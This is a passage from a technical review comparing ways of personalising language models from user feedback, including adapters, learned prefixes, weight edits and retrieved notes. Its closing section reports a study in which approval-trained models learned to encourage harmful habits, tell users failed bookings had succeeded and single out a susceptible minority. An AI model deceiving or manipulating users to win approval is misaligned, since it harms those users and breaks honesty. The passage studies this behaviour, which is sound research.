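Wang and colleagues suggest that sharing helped because the three goals are related. Sharing also gave the model more data. If the figures count each user's own sessions, the shared model had learnt from about 30 sessions by the time each user had completed ten.

The shared model could serve all three because each gave it a different kind of task. The prompts for solving a problem, grading a solution and commenting on the grades look different, so one set of weights can learn a style for each. Mara and Tom both ask for summaries, so a shared model couldn't determine from their requests alone which style to use. They would need separate models, or some record of who is asking.

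### What a separate model for each user requires

Unlike notes or FABLE, SDPO and OpenClaw-RL need the model's token probabilities for a given text and permission to change its weights. In practice, this requires an open model or one's own model.

The SDPO update takes only one extra pass over an existing answer, and in Li and colleagues' comparison it used less compute than training on example answers or direct preference optimisation. Once trained, the model needs no stored history in its prompt, so the compute per request doesn't grow as feedback accumulates.

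The machinery around the update requires far more computing resources. Wang and colleagues used eight graphics processors for a model with 4 billion weights: four to train it, two to answer requests and two to run the judge. A single user would leave most of them idle most of the time. If Mara produced five scored samples a day, the system would take about three days to collect the 16 it needs for one update, whereas written notes can take effect on the next request.

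Keeping a separate copy of the model for each user also takes a lot of storage. At two bytes per weight, a full copy of a 4-billion-weight model takes up 8 gigabytes, or 8 terabytes for a thousand users, whereas the vectors in VARS need only about 2 kilobytes per user. Separate copies are also awkward to run, since a server can't answer Mara and Tom with the same loaded weights. Small adapters reduce these problems considerably, but training them still requires access to the model.

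Mistakes are also harder to correct. If the model has learnt the wrong lesson from a hurried remark, Mara can only try to correct it with more replies or ask for an earlier copy of the weights, which would lack everything useful the model has learnt since. Wang and colleagues warn that weights trained this way may contain private information and that misleading or malicious feedback could corrupt them.

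Some designs still update the weights but avoid a full model for each person. In *COPE*, Cao, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained one shared model together with a small set of numbers for each user, which the model reads as if they were extra words at the start of the prompt. They updated both after each of 51 rounds with 256 simulated users. When a user gave no feedback, the model predicted the score the user would have given and learnt from that. With feedback on only a quarter of the answers, the average score rose from 2.36 to 4.58 out of 10. A trained model that read written profiles instead of these numbers reached 4.45, and adding retrieved past conversations to COPE raised its score to 5.08.

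Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, use feedback to train a few reusable adapters rather than separate weights for each user. One adapter might tutor by explanation and another by questions, and a small classifier chooses between them based on the conversation. The original model stays fixed and acts as the teacher, and training skips answers that need no correction. In single-turn tests, a judge preferred the resulting model's answers 61 per cent of the time over those of a model trained on every answer.

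When a simulated student changed their preferred teaching style mid-lesson, the classifier could switch adapters on the next turn without retraining, because both styles were already in the weights. Students were satisfied with 76.7 per cent of turns, compared with 79.2 per cent for a version that knew about the change in advance. A user who wants something outside the catalogue would still need a note or further training.

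## A separate adapter for each user, and how much of it is personal

A user whose taste isn't covered by a catalogue of shared adapters could have their own adapter. The standard example is OPPU (One PEFT Per User), which Tan and colleagues introduced in 2024. PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA. A developer first trains a model for a task on many people's data, then freezes it and trains a private adapter on each user's history.

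Sui, Malla and colleagues (*Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, 2026) ran OPPU on Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights. Each user's adapter adjusts 64 of the model's weight tables and has 65,536 numbers for each, or 4.19 million in all. At two bytes per number, that is 8.39 megabytes per user, or 8.39 terabytes for a million users.

A private adapter also needs a lot of one person's data. When sorting articles into news categories, the shared model was right 78.3 per cent of the time. OPPU reached 79.3 per cent with either one or 32 of the user's past articles, and 80.1 per cent with the full history, which averaged 220 articles. On macro-F1, a measure that counts rare categories as much as common ones, OPPU did no better than the shared model until it had at least 16 articles.

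### Overlap between separately trained adapters

Sui and colleagues then tested how much of a private adapter is specific to its owner. An adapter adds a correction D to a weight table. Its update energy, the sum of the squares of all the numbers in D, measures how large the correction is. Each column of D has 4,096 numbers, one for each output of that part of the network, so it defines a direction in 4,096-dimensional space.

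From one group of users' adapters, scaled to equal energy, they computed the 32 directions that captured the most energy on average. They then took adapters belonging to other users and calculated

coverage = ‖QᵀD‖² / ‖D‖²

where Q holds the 32 directions and ‖·‖² means the sum of squares. If D were a single column containing 3 and 4, its energy would be 9 + 16 = 25, and the direction of the first number alone would cover 9/25, or 36 per cent.

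On four tasks, the 32 shared directions covered 54.1 to 67.9 per cent of the update energy in unseen users' adapters. Random directions covered 0.78 per cent, which is 32 divided by 4,096.

That baseline is very easy to beat, so a second control is more informative. Sui and colleagues shuffled the training examples among invented users and trained an adapter for each. Directions from these adapters covered 37.7 to 53.6 per cent of the energy in real users' adapters. Much of the overlap therefore comes from what any adapter would learn from this kind of data. Keeping each real person's examples together raised this coverage by 14 to 21 percentage points.

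Coverage can also be high when people want different things. Squaring removes the sign, so if Mara's adapter pushed the output towards brevity and Tom's pushed it equally far towards length, one shared direction would cover both. The test also ignores which inputs trigger the push, so two adapters can share all their output directions but apply them to completely different inputs.

Sui and colleagues also tested whether the directions were useful. For each request, they calculated how strengthening each of eight shared directions would change the model's error, ranked the directions by that effect, and compared the rankings between requests. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, two news requests from the same user scored 0.400 on average, and requests from different users scored 0.059. For movie tags, the figures were 0.145 and 0.008. So people differ consistently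 in which directions help them. But differences between one user's own requests accounted for 61 per cent of the variation on news and 83 per cent on movie tags, and an OPPU adapter applies the same correction to all of a user's requests.

### LINEUP: 32 shared factors and eight private numbers

LINEUP, the system that Sui and colleagues built on these findings, replaces private adapters with 32 shared rank-4 LoRA adapters, which they call factors. LINEUP trains all the factors together on many users' data, so no factor represents any one person.

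To choose among them, LINEUP averages the frozen model's numerical representations of the words in a user's history and compresses the result to 256 numbers. A learned table turns these into a score for each factor. The highest-scoring factors become candidates (four for classification and rating tasks, 16 for writing tasks). The current request then adjusts the scores, and the top four factors form a weighted sum:

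D = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃ + w₄F₄

Each weight is proportional to the exponential of the factor's score. If only two factors were active and Mara's history gave them scores of 1 and 0, their weights would be 73 and 27 per cent. If her current request added 2 to the second factor's score, the weights would swap. Computing these weights requires no training on Mara's data.

The only part that LINEUP trains for each user is a code c of eight numbers. At one to three of the model's middle layers, it adds a correction to the internal state h:

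h′ = h + Vc

All users share the table V. LINEUP first estimates c from the user's history, then trains only c for ten steps on examples from that history.

The code takes up 16 bytes, compared with 8.39 megabytes for the OPPU adapter. LINEUP must also store the user's history, or at least the 32 factor scores calculated from it, which would take another 64 bytes. The shared parts take up 151 megabytes, so LINEUP needs less storage than OPPU once there are 17 users.

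### Results on stored histories

Sui and colleagues tested LINEUP on six tasks from LaMP, where a system scores well if its output matches what the person wrote or chose. Nobody reacted to LINEUP's answers, so the results don't show how it would learn from live feedback. The test users were the most active people in the data, with average histories of 56 to 960 records.

In the table, the rating error is the average distance between the predicted score and the user's real score on a five-point scale, so lower is better. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the output shares with the user's own text, and its maximum is 1.

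| Task | Shared model | OPPU | LINEUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie tags (accuracy) | 0.470 | 0.619 | 0.645 |
| News categories (accuracy) | 0.783 | 0.801 | 0.822 |
| Product ratings (average error) | 0.221 | 0.181 | 0.152 |
| News headlines (ROUGE-1) | 0.186 | 0.216 | 0.222 |
| Scholarly titles (ROUGE-1) | 0.477 | 0.535 | 0.564 |
| Tweet paraphrases (ROUGE-1) | 0.520 | 0.564 | 0.594 |

LINEUP also beat five other personalised methods wherever they could run, though some of its leads were small. On news categories, it was 0.4 points more accurate than the next best method, which is less than the variation between its own training runs. The rating test had only 112 reviews, and LINEUP's total error across them was about three points lower than OPPU's.

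With a single past article, LINEUP sorted news with 80.6 per cent accuracy, which was higher than OPPU's accuracy with the full history. On headline writing, LINEUP scored 0.219 with one past record and 0.222 with all of them, while OPPU scored 0.215 and 0.216. A system can't learn much about a journalist's style from one headline, so on this task both had probably learnt more about writing headlines in general than about the individual.

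Removing parts of LINEUP gives a better idea of how much of each adapter is personal. On movie tags, the full method was 17.5 points more accurate than the shared model. The factors alone, without the eight-number code, supplied 16.4 of those points. The first guess at the code added 0.5, and training it on the user's examples added 0.6. On scholarly titles, that training added 0.9 points out of a total gain of 8.7. The choice of factors mattered far more: when the candidates were chosen at random, accuracy on movie tags fell from 63.4 to 49.7 per cent. So on these tasks, most of the personal information lies in which shared patterns suit a user, and very little has to be learnt from scratch.

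Sui and colleagues also work out when training the code is worthwhile. In a simplified case where error rises with the square of the distance from the ideal code, adjusting the code in a given direction reduces the expected error exactly when

(q + 2ρ) · E[d²] > σ²/n

Here d is the distance between the first guess and the user's ideal, q is how steeply error rises, ρ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the guess, σ² is the noise and n is the number of examples. With q = 1, ρ = 0.1 and σ² = 1, a user with d = 0.2 needs at least 21 examples before training helps, and a user with d = 0.4 needs six. Individual training therefore helps after fewer examples when the user is more unusual, provided that V can express what they want. Like PReF's shared reward features, LINEUP's shared parts can't represent a taste that lies outside them. Each task also has its own bank, so nothing LINEUP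 learns from Mara's headlines carries over to her product reviews.

### Generating an adapter instead of training one

A hypernetwork is a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. In *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026) used one to produce a private adapter on a phone, which can run a small language model but lacks the memory to train it.

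The phone's own language model, with a small extra adapter, reads eight examples of the user's writing and condenses them into one list of numbers. Small networks then turn this list into the A and B tables of a LoRA adapter. In effect, they produce 16 coefficients for each table and use them to mix 16 learned tables, so this design also builds a private adapter from shared parts. Google trained the hypernetwork in advance on about 10,000 to 15,000 users per task. Each training step generated an adapter from some of a user's examples and measured how well it predicted that user's other examples.

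One test used a model of 1 billion weights with rank-4 adapters to write users' Amazon reviews. The average ROUGE-1 score, out of 100, was 33.06 with one shared adapter, 33.27 with a trained private adapter and 34.08 with a generated one. The generated adapter improved the score for 77 per cent of users, compared with 60 per cent for the trained one. For scholarly titles, the generated adapter improved the score for only 55 per cent of users.

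These comparisons put trained adapters at a disadvantage, since each got only two training steps on the same eight examples. That is realistic for a new phone user but doesn't show what training on a long history could achieve. In Sui and colleagues' tests, where histories were much longer, an earlier hypernetwork, Profile-to-PEFT, did worse than OPPU on five of the six tasks. Generating an adapter seems to work better when a user has few examples, while training one privately catches up as examples accumulate.

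When Augenstein and colleagues gave each user an adapter made from someone else's examples, the average review score fell to 31.93, below the shared adapter's 33.06. The generated adapters therefore do contain something personal. Augenstein and colleagues expect the method to work poorly for people unlike anyone in the training data, and think only training on such a person's own data would help much.

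A generated adapter could adjust quickly to preference drift, because the hypernetwork can produce a replacement from eight newer examples without unlearning anything. But the phone would have to keep the hypernetwork's 14 million extra weights, which Augenstein and colleagues suggest deleting once the adapter exists.

### TAP-PER: a private prefix and a memory of past records

TAP-PER, the method in *Beyond Retrieval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), still trains some parameters separately for each user, but far fewer. Each user gets a prefix of eight lists of 4,096 numbers, or 32,768 in total. The model processes the prefix like eight extra words placed before the request, much as in COPE. Shared weights, including one adapter for all users, help the model use the prefix.

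A second prefix comes from the user's past records and changes with each request. A shared network scores every record for relevance, then lowers the score according to the record's age and how many records have followed it:

adjusted score = s − λ_t · ln(1 + age) − λ_o · ln(1 + records since)

The weight of each record is proportional to the exponential of its adjusted score, and λ_t and λ_o are learned during training. If λ_t were 0.5 and age were in days, a record from yesterday would count about seven times as much as an equally relevant one from 99 days ago, before the second penalty is applied. Removing both penalties reduced accuracy on movie tags from 75.1 to 71.4 per cent.

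On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, TAP-PER matched or beat OPPU and the other methods on every measure across six LaMP tasks. With a smaller Qwen model, it scored below OPPU on the scholarly title task.

The private part mattered much more in TAP-PER than in LINEUP. On movie tags, TAP-PER reached 75.1 per cent with both prefixes, 65.7 per cent without the private one and 59.5 per cent with neither. The private prefix therefore accounted for 9.4 of the 15.6 points gained, whereas LINEUP's eight-number code accounted for 1.1 of 17.5. The two systems used different base models, and TAP-PER's shared parts had trained on the test users' own histories. Even so, the contrast suggests that how much of an adapter has to be private depends on how much the shared parts can already extract from the user's history.

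The table compares storage at two bytes per number. The systems used different base models, so the figures are only a rough guide.

| System | Private numbers per user | Storage per user | Shared numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPPU | 4.19 million | 8.39 MB | 6.3 million |
| Generated adapter (1-billion-weight model) | 630,272 | 1.26 MB | 14.1 million |
| TAP-PER | 32,768 | 66 KB, plus 8 KB per past record | about 205 million |
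| LINEUP | 8 | 16 bytes, plus history or factor scores | 75.6 million |

Cao and colleagues point out that TAP-PER trains about 130 times fewer parameters per user than OPPU. But the stored records cancel most of that saving for heavy users, because a thousand records take up 8.2 megabytes, about as much as an OPPU adapter.

### Which parts to update as feedback arrives

Cao and colleagues also simulated a stream of feedback. They trained TAP-PER on the older half of each user's history, then supplied the newer half in five batches and tested it after each batch. One version updated only the private prefix, a second also updated the shared parts, and a third retrained everything from scratch on all the data so far.

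Updating the private and shared parts together ended within about one point of full retraining on both movie tags and scholarly titles. Updating the prefix alone brought steady improvement on titles but less on movie tags, probably because users had less movie-tag data. User histories averaged 443 records for titles and 56 for movie tags, so a batch held about 44 records per user for titles and five or six for movie tags.

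However, only the prefix-only version keeps one user's feedback from affecting other people, and it learns less from sparse feedback.

Computing time is a minor obstacle. With ten past headlines, updating a user's prefix took 1.3 seconds, while training an OPPU adapter took 4.2. With 200 headlines, the times were 19 and 76 seconds. But Cao and colleagues warn that updates from one or two examples can be unstable, and recommend using just the shared parts until a user has supplied more. Errors did less damage once there was plenty of data. Corrupting 30 per cent of the feedback on titles lowered a related ROUGE score only from 0.476 to 0.468. The "feedback" was always a stored record of what the user had written or chosen, and the test questions stayed the same throughout, so the simulation didn't test a real change of preference.

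### Coco: learning while the computer is idle

A server doesn't need to store a million adapters if each user's own computer holds one. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, a desktop assistant that watches the screen through a local model and decides when to offer help. Coco treats a suggestion as right if the user opens it and wrong if the user dismisses or ignores it. An assistant that learnt only from this feedback could avoid mistakes by staying silent, so Coco also searches its records for moments when it offered no help but the user later got stuck, repeated the same work or asked an AI for help.

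The local model rewrites its wrong decisions as corrected examples. Coco can use these to train a LoRA adapter or to revise a list of written rules in its prompt.

Both kinds of learning compete with the assistant for the same processor, so Coco postpones them. Light revision jobs can start after one minute of inactivity. Full personalisation waits for a longer idle period, whose length Shao and colleagues don't specify, or for the user to switch on a sleep mode. If the user comes back, Coco pauses the job and later resumes it from a checkpoint.

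The delay therefore depends on the user's breaks. If Mara dismisses a suggestion at nine and works without a pause until lunch, Coco's rules or weights will stay the same all morning, and if lunch is too short they may not change until the evening. The prompt also includes Coco's last few observations and Mara's reactions to them, so the model can take the dismissal into account straight away, but only until newer observations replace it in the prompt.

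Ten people used Coco at work for a week, and its F1 score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. F1 is high only if an assistant catches most of the moments when help is welcome and rarely interrupts at others. But in this study Coco learned by revising written rules, without training any weights. Shao and colleagues also had no comparison group using a version that didn't learn, so part of the rise could come from people getting used to the assistant.

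One of the researchers examined the rules from their own week with Coco. By the second day, Coco had learnt to offer help when a "TODO" was visible. By the fifth, it offered help only when the user was filling one in, not when they were scrolling through the document.

Shao and colleagues tested the adapter version only on four simulated personas, with a separate adapter for each. With Qwen3.5-9B, the model from the user study, the F1 score was 0.186 before learning, 0.455 with adapters and 0.483 with written rules. Written rules also scored higher with a larger Qwen model (0.433 against 0.314), while adapters scored slightly higher with a model from Nvidia (0.349 against 0.321).

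## The same user history stored as weights and as retrievable text

Coco's written rules and its adapters were learnt from the same kind of events, but each received only one overall score. A single score can hide the difference when a system imitates a user's writing well but remembers what they said poorly. Deng (2026) therefore tested style and facts separately in *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*.

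Deng, an independent researcher, ran several versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. One had no information about the user. Another searched the user's history as text and put the five most relevant passages in the prompt. A third used a private LoRA adapter trained on that history.

### An author's style

The style test used 50 real authors from a public collection of short stories. Deng held back five stories by each author, hid the last 100 characters of each story, and measured the probability that each version of the model assigned to the hidden text.

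The score is the average natural logarithm of each token's probability, measured in nats. A gain of one nat makes the typical token e (about 2.72) times as probable. Without any history, the model gave the authors' tokens a typical probability of 3.2 per cent. The adapter improved the score by 0.473 nats, raising that probability to 5.1 per cent. Retrieval improved it by 0.060 nats, to 3.4 per cent, and putting the author's full history in the prompt improved it only slightly more, by 0.076 nats. The adapter beat retrieval on 240 of the 250 endings.

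Readers might not notice the difference. When language models compared endings written by the two systems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the adapter's in 60 per cent of decided cases, Claude Opus 4.8 in 68 per cent and Amazon's Nova Premier in 46 per cent. Deng also judged 30 pairs and preferred the adapter's ending in 23 of the 29 decided cases. Sonnet's choices on the same 30 pairs were evenly split.

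The gain also depended on the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the adapter's advantage over retrieval was 0.003 nats, indistinguishable from zero. Llama already predicted the stories better than Qwen without any history, so an adapter had less to add. Deng had also tuned the training settings on Qwen.

### Facts the user never mentioned

For the factual test, Deng used 50 invented people, each with a biography of about 3,000 characters written by Claude. Half the questions were about facts in the biography, and the rest were about plausible facts it didn't contain, such as whether the person had ever mentioned a peanut allergy. The paper describes both tests as covering the same 50 users, but the people and the adapter settings were different.

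| System | Correct on facts in the history | Correct denial of facts not in it |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| Retrieval, told to deny if nothing relevant appears | 35.3% | 99.0% |
| Adapter | 73.7% or 56.3% | 8.7% |
| Adapter, told to deny if unsure | 70.7% or 42.0% | 53.3% |

The 90-point gap between retrieval and the plain adapter reflects the prompt as well as how the history was stored, because only the retrieval prompt told the model when to answer "no, we have not discussed that". The last row controls for this by giving the adapter a similar instruction, which closed 44.6 points of the gap and left 45.7. The instructions still differed, because with retrieval the model had to judge whether the passages in its prompt were relevant, while with the adapter it had to judge its own certainty, which is harder. Deng adds that the adapters were trained only on true facts, with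 no questions whose right answer was no.

The paper gives two sets of figures for recall of facts in the history under the same conditions. The higher set is in the main results table, and the lower set is in the introduction and an appendix. The adapter beats retrieval in both, but the instruction lowers the adapter's recall by 3 points in one set and by 14 in the other. If a user asked equal numbers of both kinds of question, retrieval would be right 67 per cent of the time, and the adapter with the instruction would be right 62 or 48 per cent of the time, depending on the set.

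Retrieval scored 99 per cent on facts absent from the history but only 35.3 per cent on facts that were in it. The low second score makes the first less impressive, because a system that always answered no would score 100 per cent on absent facts. A 3,000-character biography fills only about three passages of the size Deng used, so the five retrieved passages should have covered all of it. The model therefore probably answered no even when the fact was in its prompt.

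The adapter's failure to deny absent facts did carry over to Llama, where it correctly denied 3.0 per cent of them, compared with 96.7 per cent for retrieval. With the instruction, the gap was 79 points. In another experiment on Qwen, Deng set part of the adapter to zero in layers 21 to 35. Correct denials rose from 40 to 73 per cent, but recall of real facts fell from 42 to 22 per cent. The same weights seem to produce both real and invented facts, so suppressing the invented ones also reduces recall of the real ones.

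Detecting missing information matters for preferences as well as facts. A PAHF agent asks Avery a question when its notes don't contain the preference it needs. An adapter gives the surrounding software no comparable sign that a preference is missing, so the agent may act on a preference the user never expressed.

### Predicting how someone rates a product

Deng also trained adapters on real product reviews by 50 people in the LaMP benchmark, then tested them on predicting the star ratings of other reviews by the same people. The adapters were right 31.5 per cent of the time, while always answering 5 would have been right 59.5 per cent. About a fifth of the answers weren't a single digit. Some of these read "4/5", and others continued in the style of a review.

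Deng attributes the failure to broken output format, because one score rose from 31.5 to 100 per cent when the software allowed only the digits 1 to 5. That score can't measure rating accuracy. Of the original 200 answers, 159 were already single digits, and at least 96 of those were wrong. The restriction should leave those 96 unchanged, so accuracy couldn't exceed 52 per cent. Judging by an appendix, the score appears to measure whether the output is a valid digit, and rating prediction is reported separately. On that separate measure, the restriction raised the original adapters from 41 to 60 per cent, and the best alternative training method reached 66. Format therefore explains part of the failure, but most of the repaired adapters did only slightly better than always guessing 5.

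Each adapter had trained on only about five reviews, starting from a general chat model. OPPU did much better on this kind of task, using long histories and a model that had already learnt the task. Deng's result is evidence against training an adapter on a handful of reviews, but weaker evidence against adapters in general.

Raw examples worked well in a study that changed no weights. *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (Byrne, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of giving a model a person's history. One put the person's most relevant past reviews in the prompt. The other had the model condense the history into a short description of the person, following a shared instruction that an optimiser had refined on 40 other people.

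Across 200 new users, the average error was 0.425 stars with the descriptions, 0.290 with three retrieved reviews and 0.250 with 20. A description such as "a generous reviewer" doesn't show when this person gives four stars and when they give five. On news categories, accuracy was 79.0 per cent with retrieval and 76.5 per cent with the descriptions, a difference that could be due to chance.

Optimisation also didn't improve how well the instruction adapted the model to individual users. The optimised instruction did no better than the handwritten one it started from (0.400), or than one refined on histories paired with the wrong users (0.425). Even when preferences are stored as text rather than weights, the form of the text matters, because a summary and the examples behind it can perform very differently.

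### Edits confined to one address

An adapter acts on every token, so training it on facts about Mara can also change how the model handles unrelated text. In *User as Engram*, Li (2026) measured this side effect and tested a more local weight edit.

Li's models use a design called Engram, which adds a lookup table to the model. At each position, the last few tokens determine which rows of the table the model reads. To store the name of Mara's doctor, the software finds the roughly 16 rows for "my doctor is" and changes their contents until the model continues the phrase with the right name. The server inserts Mara's rows before processing her request and restores the original rows afterwards.

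On a model with 1.22 billion weights, private adapters more than tripled the average prediction error on unrelated text, while the table edits raised it by less than 0.01%. Storing 100 facts took 88 kilobytes with the edits and 14.2 megabytes with an adapter. However, this model had not been trained to follow instructions. On four ordinary chat models, adapters improved answers to indirect questions on average and made them worse for at most a fifth of users.

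Because the table edits are precise, they are also narrow. When a question used the stored wording, retrieval was nearly perfect and the edits produced the right answer 68 per cent of the time. With reworded questions, the edits reached 96.9 per cent, against 75.0 for the best retrieval method, but only because Li had stored each fact under every expected wording. The edited model also rarely combined facts. For example, if Mara's doctor is Patel and Patel works at Globex, the model should be able to say where Mara's doctor works, but it answered such questions correctly only 12.9 per cent of the time unless they ended in the stored words.

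Li therefore added one shared adapter, trained on other users, to supply the reasoning. This raised the share of indirect questions the model answered from 6 per cent with private adapters alone to 44 per cent. Retrieval with the same shared adapter reached 54 per cent when there were 34 facts to search and 47 per cent when there were 1,000. The extra facts belonged to other people, so a system that searched only Mara's notes would avoid much of that decline.

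Li tested only facts, and the method would probably work less well for preferences. A doctor's name comes after a few predictable words, but Mara's preference for short summaries has to apply however she phrases the request, and it concerns the whole answer rather than the next word.

### What a personal history can reveal

Both approaches depend on the history containing the preference. *From Retrieval to Weights* (Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the web pages that 150 real people had visited, according to their Google search histories. For each person, the researchers trained an adapter on a 0.6-billion-weight model and compared it with retrieving five passages from the same pages. The participants had answered 36 general-knowledge questions, and the researchers checked whether the model chose the same answers, including the wrong ones.

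The adapters learned something specific to each person. Each improved predictions of its owner's unseen pages by 0.380 nats per token, 0.107 more than it improved predictions of other people's pages. But after a correction for the model's bias towards certain phrases, the share of answers that matched the person's barely changed, going from 33.7 to 32.9 per cent. On questions the person had got wrong, the probability of their particular mistake fell from 27.4 to 23.0 per cent. The adapters had made the model better informed without making its choices more like the person's, and retrieval added almost nothing. Page visits don't show whether someone remembered or agreed with what was on the page.

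How well adapters compare with retrieval also depends on how varied a user's history is. In *Fast and Accurate*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) grouped users by how similar the subjects of their past records were. For users with scattered histories, adapters did noticeably worse than retrieval, and combining the two did worse than retrieval alone. For users with concentrated histories, adapters did about as well as retrieval. Earlier studies had often found retrieval better on average across all users, but those averages hid this difference.

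Yang and colleagues' system trains an adapter on the concentrated part of a user's history and keeps the rest as text, which it searches only when a request falls outside what the adapter covers. In their tests, the system had the best accuracy and answered 14.4 to 46.6 per cent faster than the best competing method. If Tom has written hundreds of similar client emails and three wedding speeches, the system would train the adapter on the emails and keep the speeches as searchable text.

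### Matching the preference to the store

Preferences that a user can state are best kept as text. An instruction such as "Cite a source for every figure" fits in one sentence, can include a condition, and can take effect on the next request. Even SDPO, after many rounds of feedback, only roughly matched a model that had the user's full profile in its prompt.

The case for adapters is stronger when a preference is hard to describe. Tom may recognise an email that sounds like him but be unable to explain his rhythm or choice of words. Deng's Qwen result suggests that an adapter can learn some of this from dozens of texts, but given the Llama result, a developer would have to test each model. For habits of judgement, such as how freely someone gives five stars, Byrne and colleagues' results favour keeping the original examples.

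A preference that applies only today should be stored as text rather than in an ordinary adapter, which can't make it expire. Text also suits unusual preferences that apply to a few tasks, because a search can retrieve them when they are relevant and leave them out otherwise. An adapter suits a pattern that appears in most of what the user does.

Deng recommends combining the two stores and tested ways of choosing between them for each question. A small classifier that read only the question chose better than methods based on the language model's confidence. But the test questions were of two artificial kinds, and the classifier could tell from their wording 89 per cent of the time whether the fact was in the history. The wording wouldn't help with Mara's question "Have I told you about my allergy?", which is the same whether or not she has. Deng predicts that a combined system will match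 the better store on every measure, but hasn't yet tested one.

### Inspection and correction

Text is easy to read, but *Latent Personal Memory* (2026) points out that in text-based memory systems, each user's index grows with their history. A user with years of notes may struggle to check them all.

Deng's results show why asking the model questions is an unreliable way to inspect an adapter. If Mara asked whether the assistant had learnt anything about her health, it might describe an allergy she had never mentioned. Engram rows are easier to trace because the software can identify which words lead to which rows, but their contents are still numbers that Mara can't read or edit.

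The user or the agent can correct a note by rewriting it, but correcting an adapter takes further training, and the old information may survive. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Some Memories Must Fade*, tested this with 909 simulated histories, each covering two to four years, in which some facts changed or expired. The right answer about an expired fact was "Unknown". The best ordinary adapter method recalled 82 per cent of facts while they were valid, but none of the ordinary methods ever answered "Unknown" after a fact had expired.

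Their alternative stores each fact in two of an adapter's 32 columns and lets each column fade at its own rate:

column after t days = original column × exp(−t / τ)

With τ = 25, a column loses 63 per cent of its strength in 25 days, and with τ = 20,000 it loses less than 2 per cent in a year. A small network determines whether a new fact is stored, how strongly, and for how long. Averaged over five kinds of fact, this system was right 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a retrieval-based manager and 42 per cent for the best ordinary adapter. So weights can be made to forget, and in this test weights that did so were slightly more accurate than retrieved text. But when two facts share a column, the newer one sets the fading rate for both, so a note about today's lunch could make part of an older memory fade too soon.

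### Deletion

Gradual fading is too slow for a user who wants a detail removed immediately. Software can delete a note from a text store at once, but it also has to find every copy of the detail. PAHF merges similar notes, so a detail the user wants removed may remain in a combined note or a summary. Recording which conversation each note came from would make those copies easier to find.

A developer can easily delete a whole private adapter, but removing one fact from it is much harder. The dependable method is to train a new adapter on the history without that fact, so the developer must have kept the rest of the history as text. If training on Mara's history has also changed weights shared with other people, deleting her adapter does not undo those changes.

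With Engram, the server can delete a user's rows and stop inserting them. Removing a single fact may disrupt the others, because Li's method adjusts all of a user's rows together when there are many facts, and the remaining rows may have values that work only alongside the deleted ones. Li didn't test this.

### Context cost and obedience

In Li's tests, retrieved facts added 16 to 63 tokens to the prompt, while table edits and adapters added none. Longer records add more tokens. Yang and colleagues found that retrieving four past items more than doubled the response time compared with an adapter alone, mostly because the model had more text to process.

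Training on a user's history saves the most context when the alternative is to put the whole history in the prompt. *ProTTT* (2026) describes a system that trains a compact memory on each user's history. In one test, the system cut the average prompt from 18,900 tokens to 748 and the response time from 273.5 to 26.2 milliseconds, after a single preparation step of 2.82 seconds per user. A few one-line preferences would take up far less room than a full history, so saving context is a weak reason to move them into weights.

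A note also works only if the model follows it, and in the TellOnce tests models often failed to follow rules in their prompts. An adapter doesn't rely on the model following a note, but training it can damage the model's ability to follow other instructions, such as a request from Mara to answer "in three lines". Deng's adapters, for example, continued a review instead of giving a rating.

Neither weights nor retrievable text is enough to enforce a rule that must never fail. If Mara wants to read every email before it goes out, the surrounding software can block the send command until she approves, whatever the model has read or learnt.

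## When one user's approval is a misleading signal

A system can learn exactly what pleases someone and still serve that person badly. Most of the systems described so far learn from some form of approval, such as a chosen answer, thanks or the absence of a complaint. Mara's approval is a good guide to how long she wants her summaries to be, but a poor guide to whether they are accurate. It is even less reliable when she wants to hear something untrue or harmful.

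### Training on the approval of simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on approval from simulated users. Before this training, the small Meta model behaved safely in most of their tests. Some users wanted support for a harmful habit, some were wondering whether to try something risky, some asked political questions, and some asked the model to book travel with a tool that failed without the user seeing the error.

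Language models played the users and rated each reply from the user's point of view on a ten-point scale, as the shorter post *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs* explains. Training treated especially good ratings as a thumbs-up and especially bad ones as a thumbs-down, then repeated the process with the updated model. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging harmful habits, agreeing with extreme political views and telling people that failed bookings had succeeded.

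In a second version of the support conversations, most simulated users rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement of their harmful habit. Even when the minority was 2 per cent, the model learnt to encourage the habit in those users and kept giving everyone else sound advice. It distinguished the groups by cues in the information it had about each user.

A model can gain by treating susceptible users differently even if they are a small minority. Suppose sound advice earns +1 from most users and −1 from the 2% who are susceptible, and encouragement earns the reverse. A model that always gives sound advice averages 0.96, and one that always encourages averages −0.96. A model that can tell the two groups apart and gives each the response it rewards averages 1. Pooling therefore protects the minority only while the model can't recognise them, and personalisation is meant to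 help it recognise users. With a separate adapter for each person, a susceptible user would supply all the feedback. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in that case but didn't test it.

The experiment shows that approval training can produce targeting, but not how often it would happen with real people. Conversations lasted one or two turns, and Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected problems. The models are old and small by today's standards, although the effect appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion weights. Meta's experiment with heart reactions and the GPT-4o update both involved real users, but neither shows whether a model trained on approval treats susceptible people differently.

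### Remedies that partly worked

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75 per cent of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the support conversations. The examples did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training worked better. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions was consistently best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the trained model began to discourage people from booking at all.

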